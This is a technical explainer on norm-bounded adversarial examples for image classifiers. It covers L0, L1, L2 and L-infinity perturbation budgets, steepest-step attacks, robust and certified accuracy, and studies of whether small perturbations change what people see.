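# Turning gradients into bounded perturbations: L0, L2 and L-infinity budgets in adversarial examples

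## What is a norm-bounded adversarial attack?

A norm-bounded adversarial attack changes an input to a machine learning model so that the model gives a wrong answer, while keeping the size of the change within a stated limit. The changed input is an adversarial example, and its difference from the original is the perturbation, $\delta$. A norm measures the size of the perturbation as a single number, and the budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest size allowed. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, where a perturbation that changes the model's answer is often too faint for a person to notice.

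Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and image they tried, they found a nearly identical image that the network got wrong, even though a network that recognises objects well would be expected to tolerate tiny changes. Random noise is far less damaging. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51 percent. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

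Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to models behaving too much like linear functions. Suppose a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$. An attacker who shifts every input by $\varepsilon$, each in the harmful direction, moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of inputs, so shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. They used the same reasoning to derive the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that takes little compute.

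### Scores, loss, margin and gradient

Write an image as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. The set of all such vectors, $[0,1]^d$, is the image box. A classifier computes one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest score. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

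$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

If $y$ is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is $L(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$. It is close to zero when the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score:

$$m(x,y) = f_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x)$$

A negative margin means that the model is wrong.

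Suppose a three-class model gives an image the scores (2.0, 1.0, 0.1), and the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, the loss is 0.42 and the margin is 1.0. If a perturbation changes the scores to (1.2, 1.5, 0.1), the loss rises to 0.99, the margin drops to −0.3 and the attack has succeeded. A different perturbation might produce (1.0, 0.9, 0.9), which raises the loss further, to 1.03, but leaves the margin at +0.1, so the model still classifies the image correctly. The loss is therefore a proxy for misclassification, though usually a good one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared several objectives and found that the choice can dramatically affect how well an attack works. For their own L2 attack, they used a difference between logits, which is a form of the margin.

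Training a network uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and differentiates with respect to the input instead. The result, $g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$, has one entry per pixel value, and backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, delivers it in one forward and one backward pass. For a small perturbation,

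$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The sign of each gradient entry shows which way to move the corresponding pixel value, and its magnitude shows how much that move matters. The gradient doesn't limit how far to move, and its linear approximation gets worse with distance.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and which changes they may make. Computing $g$ directly requires the model's architecture and weights, and an attack with access to both is called a white-box attack.

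Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, doubt that white-box access is realistic, because an intruder who can read the weights and alter the images on their way into the model might as well change the prediction directly. Carlini and Wagner defend the assumption by arguing that an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples on the original. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, instead argue that white-box access tests a system in the worst case. This second reason is enough when the goal is measurement, because keeping the weights secret may protect a model in practice for a while but does not remove any adversarial examples.

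An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular class $t$. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted perturbation is never larger than the smallest targeted one. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the closest result. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by using a target class only to steer the search and accepting any misclassification found along the way.

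### Four measures of size

For $p \geq 1$, the $L_p$ norm of a perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the sum of absolute changes, and $p=2$ gives the ordinary Euclidean length. As $p$ grows, the largest absolute change dominates the sum, and the limit is the L-infinity norm. L0 is the number of entries that change. The table lists all four for $\delta = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0)$ and for $2\delta$.

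| Measure | Formula | $\delta$ | $2\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of $i$ with $\delta_i \neq 0$ | 2 | 2 |
| L1 | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| L2 | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| L-infinity | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The last column shows why L0 is not a true norm. Doubling a vector must double its norm, but L0 stays at 2. People call it a norm by convention. This matters to an attacker because shrinking a perturbation steadily reduces the other three measures, while the L0 count stays the same until some entry reaches exactly zero.

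The norm ball for a given measure of size is the set of all perturbations within the budget. Carlini and Wagner built attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity but declined to say which best approximates human perception.

### Two problems, and why only one allows projection

An attacker with a fixed budget looks for the highest loss inside it:

$$\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

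A minimum-norm attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, whatever its size turns out to be:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

Szegedy and colleagues started with the second problem, finding the smallest perturbation that fools the model, in its targeted form and under L2. An exact solution to this problem would give more information than an exact solution to the first, which fixes the budget. If the smallest perturbation that fools the model on some image has size 0.37, then an error exists at every budget of 0.37 or above and at none below. A fixed-budget attack checks one value of $\varepsilon$ at a time.

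It is also harder to work with than the fixed-budget problem, where both conditions concern $\delta$ alone. Projecting a point onto a set means replacing it with the nearest point in that set by Euclidean distance. The norm ball and the image box have known, simple shapes, so the attacker can project onto either without knowing anything about the model. Under L-infinity, for instance, projecting onto the norm ball means clipping every entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. The attacker can therefore follow the gradient, overshoot the limit, project back and repeat. This loop is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

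The minimum-norm problem requires the model to misclassify the perturbed image, which is easy to check with one forward pass. But the shape of the set of misclassified images depends on the network's weights, and no formula gives the point in that set nearest to $x$. Projecting $x$ onto the set means finding the misclassified image nearest to it in Euclidean distance, which is the minimum-norm problem under L2 itself.

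Szegedy and colleagues avoided this difficulty by replacing the condition with a penalty. They minimised $c\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta, t)$ inside the image box, where $t$ is the target class, and searched for a weight $c$ at which the result carried the target label. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but with neural networks it isn't, so the method gives an approximation. Rony and colleagues point out that a badly chosen weight leaves the attacker with either an image that the model still classifies correctly or a larger perturbation than necessary.

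Even when we can project, the fixed-budget problem is hard to solve exactly because the loss is not concave in the input. Mucsányi and colleagues stress that an attack is not guaranteed to reach the global maximum, even inside a small ball.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Measured robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget. True robust accuracy is defined without reference to an attack. Let $r(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error on $x$, with $r(x) = 0$ if the model already misclassifies $x$. The true robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs with $r(x) > \varepsilon$. Computing it requires finding or bounding $r(x)$.

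Adversarial training is meant to raise this number by training a model on adversarial examples generated against it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to minimize the average of its losses on ordinary and perturbed images, and updated the perturbations as the network changed. Its error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. When the trained network made a mistake, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4 percent.

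Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against its results. A small inner maximum for an input would guarantee that no allowed perturbation does much damage there, but PGD gives only the largest loss it found, which may be below the true maximum. Their model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, kept 46 percent accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks, though a stronger attack could lower that figure.

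Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports an average gap on CIFAR-10 of 12.0 percentage points for models built to resist L-infinity perturbations and 7.7 points for L2, measured against the best standard model. Part of the L-infinity gap comes from differences in architecture, since it shrinks to 7.6 points against standard models of the same architecture.

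### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

The 17.9 percent error that Goodfellow and colleagues reported was measured under the same one-step attack they had used in training. Rony and colleagues recount that models trained this way later proved vulnerable to attacks that take many steps. The original measurement was sound, but it covered only robustness to the one-step attack.

A single adversarial example proves that the model is not robust at that input, because anyone can check that the example lies within the budget and that the model gets it wrong. If an attack finds no adversarial example, either none exists within the budget or the attack was too weak to find it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) starts from this ambiguity. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Similarly, a minimum-norm attack that finds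 an error at distance 0.5 shows that $r(x)$ is at most 0.5.

The bound can be very loose. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks. Two years later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) described successful attacks on seven more defences. These defences shared a fault called gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to guide an attack to adversarial examples that exist. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks not yet written.

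One remedy is to test the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes building a small two-class problem around a clean image, planting an adversarial example inside the allowed set, and checking whether the attack finds it. An attack that misses the planted example is too weak to support any claim about the defence. Passing the test is less conclusive, since the real adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted one.

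A bound from the other side needs a certificate, that is, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's prediction on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. It may be far too low, because a failed proof does not imply that an adversarial example exists. For the same model, norm, budget and test inputs,

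$$\text{certified accuracy} \ \leq\ \text{true robust accuracy} \ \leq\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are directly comparable only when they use the same norm, budget and inputs, and these conditions are easy to break. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports accuracy under attack up to 30 points above certified accuracy for a detector of malicious network traffic. Its certificates come from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, and the paper attributes the wide gap to the small number of copies, 200. But the attack has an L-infinity budget, while the certificate has an L2 radius with the same numerical value. A perturbation that changes each of $d$ inputs by $r$ has L-infinity size $r$ and L2 size $r\sqrt{d}$, so the attacker may go well outside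 the region that the certificate covers. The two percentages also have different denominators, because the attack figure counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. The paper calls the comparison a consistency check, not a proof. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also compares certified L2 accuracy with accuracy under L-infinity attacks, here for image classifiers, and finds the attack curve well above the certified one at small perturbations. In both papers, the gap reflects the change of norm as well as the conservatism of the certificate, so it doesn't show how far either number is from the model's true robust accuracy.

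## What does each budget let an attacker change?

The choice of norm determines how an attacker may distribute a perturbation over the image. Under an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$, each value may independently move up or down by as much as $\varepsilon$, so the attacker can alter the whole image slightly but no part of it much. An L2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes to $\varepsilon^2$. The attacker may spread this total over many values or concentrate it on a few, but concentrating it uses up the budget faster, since doubling the change to one value quadruples its contribution to the sum. Under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, doubling a change only doubles its contribution. Under an L0 budget of $k$, the attacker may change as many as $k$ entries to any value in the allowed range, even if that turns a black pixel white.

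For an image with two values, the perturbations allowed under L-infinity fill a square centred on zero, and those allowed under L2 fill a disc. The L0 set with $k=1$ is a cross, because the attacker may change either value as far as the valid pixel range permits, but not both. For a real image, the square becomes a cube with thousands of dimensions, and the cross becomes a collection of flat pieces, one for each choice of which $k$ values to change.

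### Pixels and colour values

A colour image stores three values for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, so an L0 budget has to specify whether it counts pixels or values. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count pixels. If $\delta_{ij}$ is the change to channel $j$ of pixel $i$, their measure is

$$\sum_i \max_{j=1,2,3} \mathbb{1}[\delta_{ij} \neq 0]$$

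where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A pixel costs one unit whether one of its channels changes or all three. Counting values means replacing the maximum with a sum. A perturbation that touches $P$ pixels and $V$ values always satisfies $P \leq V \leq 3P$. An attacker with a budget of 20 pixels can therefore change 60 values, while an attacker with a budget of 20 values can fully recolour only six pixels, with two values left over.

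Papers often blur the distinction between changed coordinates and changed pixels. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes L0 as both the number of changed coordinates and the number of altered pixels, but these counts agree only for greyscale images. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) also describes L0 as a count of pixels, but gives its maximum for a 32 × 32 colour image as 3,072, which is the number of values in the image. The image has 1,024 pixels. A reader who compares two L0 results without checking which count each uses can be wrong by a factor of three.

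### The reference budgets

Scionis and colleagues list the reference budgets for AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses to rank models. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a change of 8/255 is eight steps on that scale.

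AutoAttack has no L0 version, and no L0 budget is as standard as the L2 and L-infinity budgets. The two L0-trained CIFAR-10 models in the same study used $k=120$, which is 11.7 percent of the image if $k$ counts pixels and 3.9 percent if it counts colour values. The examples below use a smaller budget of 20 pixels.

A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values. Suppose the attacker moves every one of them by the full 8/255, which puts the perturbation at a corner of the L-infinity ball. Its L2 size is

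$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

This is over three times the L2 budget. Perturbations away from the corners can exceed the budget too. If each change is drawn uniformly at random between −8/255 and 8/255, the L2 size is about 1.0, twice the budget.

With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can move every value by only about 2.3/255, or move just 254 of the 3,072 values by the full 8/255. But the attacker can also move a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the L-infinity budget. Changing twenty pixels from black to white far exceeds both budgets, with an L2 size of $\sqrt{60} \approx 7.7$.

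| Perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image | Values changed | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Budgets it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | L-infinity |
| Every value by 2.3/255 | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.50 | 0.009 | L2, L-infinity |
| One value by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | L0, L1, L2 |
| Four pixels from black to white | 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 | L0, L1 |
| Twenty pixels from black to white | 60 | 60 | 7.75 | 1 | L0 |

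### Why none of the balls contains another

These figures follow from general inequalities. If a perturbation has $s$ nonzero entries, then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \|\delta\|_2 \leq \sqrt{s}\,\|\delta\|_\infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \leq \|\delta\|_1 \leq \sqrt{s}\,\|\delta\|_2$$

For the first pair, the largest squared change is one term in the sum of squares, so the L2 size is at least as large as the largest change. Each of the $s$ nonzero terms is at most $\|\delta\|_\infty^2$, so the sum is at most $s\|\delta\|_\infty^2$. For the second pair, squaring the sum of absolute changes gives the sum of squares plus nonnegative cross terms, so L1 is at least as large as L2. The upper bound follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the $s$ absolute changes and a vector of $s$ ones. The lower bounds are exact when only one entry changes, and the upper bounds are exact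 when all $s$ changes have the same magnitude.

In $d$ dimensions, an L2 ball with budget $\varepsilon_2$ fits inside an L-infinity ball with budget $\varepsilon_\infty$ only if $\varepsilon_2 \leq \varepsilon_\infty$, because the attacker may change a single value by the full $\varepsilon_2$. It contains the L-infinity ball only if $\varepsilon_2 \geq \sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon_\infty$, which is the L2 norm of changing every value by $\varepsilon_\infty$. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon_\infty = 8/255$, these thresholds are 0.031 and 1.74. The L2 budget of 0.5 lies between them, so each ball allows perturbations that the other forbids. The L0 set doesn't fit inside either ball, since it allows large changes to a few pixels. It doesn't contain either ball, since both allow a faint change to every value, which exceeds any L0 budget smaller than the image.

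Restricting pixel values to between 0 and 1 doesn't make any of these containments hold. Any value in that range can move by at least 0.5 in one direction, so on every image the attacker can make the single change of 0.5 and can reach at least one corner of the L-infinity ball. Changing twenty pixels can always produce an L2 size of at least $0.5\sqrt{60} \approx 3.9$, although reaching the full 7.7 requires every channel of those pixels to start at 0 or 1.

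A robustness result under one norm gives only a limited guarantee under another. A proof that a CIFAR-10 model withstands every L-infinity perturbation up to 8/255 covers L2 perturbations only up to 0.031, one sixteenth of the usual L2 budget of 0.5. A proof for that L2 budget covers L-infinity perturbations only up to 2.3/255. Some threat models therefore impose or combine limits in several norms.

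The effect of a budget also depends on the size of the image. At the common resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. To allow the same root-mean-square change per value, an L2 budget has to grow by a factor of $\sqrt{49} = 7$, from 0.5 to 3.5. The ImageNet budget of 3.0 is therefore slightly stricter, at about 2.0/255 per value compared with 2.3/255 for CIFAR-10. The L1 budget would have to grow 49-fold, to 588, but the ImageNet budget is only 40. The balls still don't contain one another, as a corner of the ImageNet L-infinity ball has an L2 size of about 6.1, which exceeds the L2 budget of 3.0.

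### Does a small perturbation preserve the true label?

The budgets are geometric limits meant to keep the right answer the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* how they came to be used for this purpose. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs so that the model's answer differs from the true one. To use that definition, somebody has to supply the true label of every perturbed image. Researchers avoided this by keeping the norm of the perturbation small and assuming that the true label would not change.

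The original argument for L-infinity was that digital cameras and image files can't register changes smaller than their precision. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls L-infinity a "reasonable but arbitrary choice" and notes that people also respond to how many pixels change. The precision argument supports only changes smaller than one step on the 255-step scale, but the CIFAR-10 budget allows eight steps.

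Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, made a better case using MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. He looked for the closest pairs of digits from different classes, leaving out 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair under L0, a 3 and a 7, differed in 63 of their 784 pixels. The closest pair under L1 was a 7 and a 9, at a distance of 19.9. In both pairs, at least one pixel differed by nearly the maximum of 1. A moderate L-infinity limit therefore prevents an attacker from turning one of these digits into the other, while still allowing perturbations that are large in other norms. Under L0, L1 and L2, some digits of different classes are closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself.

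This shows that real digits from different classes are far apart under L-infinity. But most images in the ball around a digit are not in any dataset, so we can't conclude that they all still look like that digit.

Sharif and colleagues split the assumption about norms into two claims. One is that images that look alike are always a small distance apart, but this fails for slight rotations and shifts. In two examples with CIFAR-sized images, the transformed image still looked like the original, but the L2 distance was at least 15.83 and the L-infinity distance at least 0.87, each around 30 times the reference budget.

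The other claim is that images a small distance apart always look alike. To test it, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and divided them into groups that labelled either original images, images perturbed to fool a network, or images perturbed to fool both a network and people. In the L0 study, changing about 4 percent of a digit's pixels reduced correct human answers to 3 percent.

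An earlier experiment seems to contradict this, but its attack only had to fool an ordinary network. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) also used a sparse attack on MNIST, which could change up to 14.29 percent of the pixels (112 of 784). One group of 203 participants recognised 96 percent of the samples as digits and labelled 95 percent correctly. An L0 ball contains some perturbations that leave a digit readable and others that turn it into a different digit, and an attack on an ordinary network has no particular reason to find the second kind.

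Tramèr and colleagues looked for perturbations that change which digit people see in an image. For a given MNIST digit, they searched for the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to construct a perturbed version of the original. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an example counted as a success if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label.

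| Perturbation of an MNIST digit | Label changed for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful L0 examples changed 25.9 pixels on average, about 3 percent of the image. Models designed to resist large perturbations did worse on these examples than an ordinary network, which agreed with the new human labels on 80 percent of them. A model designed for L0 robustness agreed on 38 percent.

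One of the tested models came with a proof of at least 87 percent accuracy at L-infinity 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, its predictions matched the original labels 96 percent of the time, but matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63 percent of the time. On the hand-made examples, its predictions matched people's new labels 12 percent of the time. The proof is sound, but the correct label for some images changed within the budget, so the guaranteed predictions for those images were wrong.

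These MNIST budgets are roughly 10 and 13 times as large as 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues' natural-image examples also exceed the reference budgets. They replaced the main object in two ImageNet photographs at L2 distances of 19 and 22, more than six times the budget of 3.0. They also cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and report that Sharif and colleagues fooled people on CIFAR-10 at 25/255. This evidence makes large budgets hard to justify, but it doesn't settle whether 8/255 is also too large.

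### Human accuracy at the CIFAR-10 budget

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested that budget. They trained a CIFAR-10 model that kept 73.71 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, then took the 2,629 perturbed test images it got wrong. Three people and GPT-4 labelled each image and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In about 39 percent of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. In the rest, no object was clear.

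The paper estimates that average human accuracy over all 10,000 perturbed test images was 90.46 percent. This assumes that people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, which nobody checked. On that assumption, they labelled about 64 percent of the 2,629 difficult images correctly. They did better on the unperturbed versions but still made mistakes, so some of their errors came from the tiny size of the original images and not from the attack. All three people belonged to the research team. The figure is a rough estimate of how readable one set of perturbed images is, and it doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them.

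For 727 images, the attack found a perturbation within 8/255 that makes the object, such as a horse, unrecognisable to people. These perturbations are within the budget whichever model we test. The attack was trying to fool one particular network and may have missed similar perturbations of other images, so 727 is a minimum, apart from errors in the human judgements. Removing these images raises the model's measured accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent.

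The problem also becomes more visible as models become more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues describe earlier work by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that perturbations fool people more easily when the attacked network was robustly trained. Faint patterns that mean nothing to a person can fool an ordinary network. A robust network ignores many of these patterns, so the attacker has to change features that people also use.

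Norms are also only a rough guide to whether people notice a perturbation. Croce and Hein show a photograph in which an L0 attack changed only 0.04 percent of the pixels, but those pixels stand out because their colours clash with their surroundings. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants ranked perturbed images. Their rankings differed from one another by less than one choice on average, but from the ranking by L1 size by more than one. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with people's judgements of when a change becomes just noticeable. None matched, and the closest, the L3 norm, still left considerable variation.

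*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) reports pilot data in which an L2 perturbation of 5 was below the threshold for noticing noise. If the images were 224 × 224 pixels, that is a root-mean-square change of about 3.3/255 per value. The ImageNet budget of 3.0 would then be hard to see when spread evenly as noise, but the pilot doesn't cover perturbations that concentrate the same budget on a small object.

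### Real attackers and minimum requirements

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences mostly study "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. This objection would hold even if a norm matched human perception perfectly. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to evade an automated copyright detector while keeping the fight watchable. They can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers won't mind. Someone trying to trigger a voice assistant through an advertisement needs audio that sounds innocent, but there may be no original recording for it to resemble. Other attackers can submit any input they like.

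Croce and Hein have a similar complaint about L-infinity, since few real processes change every pixel slightly. They connect L0 with broken pixels, dirt on a windscreen or a sticker, but L0 ignores position, so it also allows changes scattered across the image. Gilmer and colleagues accept an L0 limit in earlier work on spam detection because it came with a realistic justification, and they exempt research with aims other than security from their criticism of norms.

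A norm ball is a poor model of most attackers, but it can still serve as a minimum requirement. A pirate who may crop a picture to evade a detector may also change every pixel value by 8/255. If such a change defeats the detector, and the pirate knows enough about the model to find it, the detector has also failed under the looser rules that allow cropping. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the detector is secure, since Sharif and colleagues note that defences built for norm-bounded attacks fail against small rotations and shifts.

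Norms are also easy to check. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect replacement, a distance that always agreed with the true labels, would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Such a distance would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. We could then store one labelled example per class and classify every new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

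Requiring a model to keep its label throughout the ball is a fair minimum only if the correct label is the same throughout the ball. The choice of budget therefore matters, apart from the problem of judging a model at a single budget. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the requirement still seems reasonable for most test images, but a perfect score would be the wrong target. Bartoldson and colleagues found roughly 280 deceptive images that a model could get right only by giving the original label when most of the people saw something else.

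## How does a gradient become a step of a given size?

A gradient shows which way to move each pixel value, and a budget limits the movement. To combine the two, suppose for a moment that the linear approximation of the loss is exact. A perturbation $\delta$ then raises the loss by $g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i\delta_i$, and the attacker has to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ g \cdot \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$$

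In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) define each step of their attacks as the steepest step of a given size. The direction of this step depends on the norm, and they point out that it can be quite different from the direction of the gradient.

### Solving the linear problem

Under L-infinity, each value can change by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others, so the attacker can choose each change separately. The term $g_i\delta_i$ reaches its maximum, $\varepsilon|g_i|$, when value $i$ moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. The steepest step is therefore $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$, where the sign is 1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative entry and 0 for zero.

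Under L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $g \cdot \delta \leq \|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, with equality only when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$. The attacker therefore rescales the gradient to length $\varepsilon$ and uses the result as the perturbation.

Under L1, each unit of change costs the same wherever the attacker spends it. The best purchase is always the value with the largest gradient entry, so the whole budget goes there:

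$$g \cdot \delta \ \leq\ \sum_i |g_i||\delta_i| \ \leq\ \max_i|g_i| \sum_i|\delta_i| \ \leq\ \varepsilon \max_i |g_i|$$

An L0 budget doesn't limit the size of a change, so the problem has no solution until we add the image box. Let $r_i$ be the room that value $i$ has in the useful direction, which is $1-x_i$ if $g_i$ is positive and $x_i$ if $g_i$ is negative. Moving the value to the edge of the box gains $|g_i|r_i$. The attacker picks the $k$ values with the largest products and moves each to the edge. If the budget counts pixels, the attacker adds up the products for each pixel's three colour channels and picks the $k$ pixels with the largest totals.

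| Budget | Steepest step | Gain in the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$ | $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$ |
| L2 | $\varepsilon\,g / \lVert g\rVert_2$ | $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$ |
| L1 | $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_j)$ on the value $j$ with the largest $\lvert g_j\rvert$, 0 elsewhere | $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_\infty$ |
| L0, with the box | the $k$ values with the largest $\lvert g_i\rvert r_i$ move to the edge | sum of those $k$ products |

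The first three rows ignore the box. For a real network, the L0 prediction is also the least reliable of the four, because a linear approximation may be far off when a value moves across its whole range.

### Dual norms

In each of the first three rows, the gain is $\varepsilon$ times some norm of the gradient, but not always the norm that limits the perturbation. This second norm is the dual norm, and its definition is the best gain available per unit of budget:

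$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \leq 1} g \cdot \delta$$

The dual of the $L_p$ norm is the $L_q$ norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$ (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*). L-infinity and L1 are therefore each other's duals, and L2 is its own. L0 has no dual norm because it isn't a norm.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain that an attacker aligns every change with the gradient, so the contributions add up, while the contributions of random noise mostly cancel. If each input value moves by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, the change in the linear model's value has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. The sign step increases that value by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, which is $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times the standard deviation for a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 gradient entries all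 have the same magnitude.

The shape of the gradient also determines which budget allows the largest gain. Suppose again that all 3,072 entries have magnitude $a$. At the reference budgets, the gains are $96.4a$ for L-infinity, $27.7a$ for L2 and $12a$ for L1. If only one entry is nonzero, with magnitude $a$, the gains are $0.031a$ for L-infinity, up to $0.5a$ for L2 and up to $a$ for L1. The L1 gain can't exceed $a$ because the image box limits the change in a single entry to 1.

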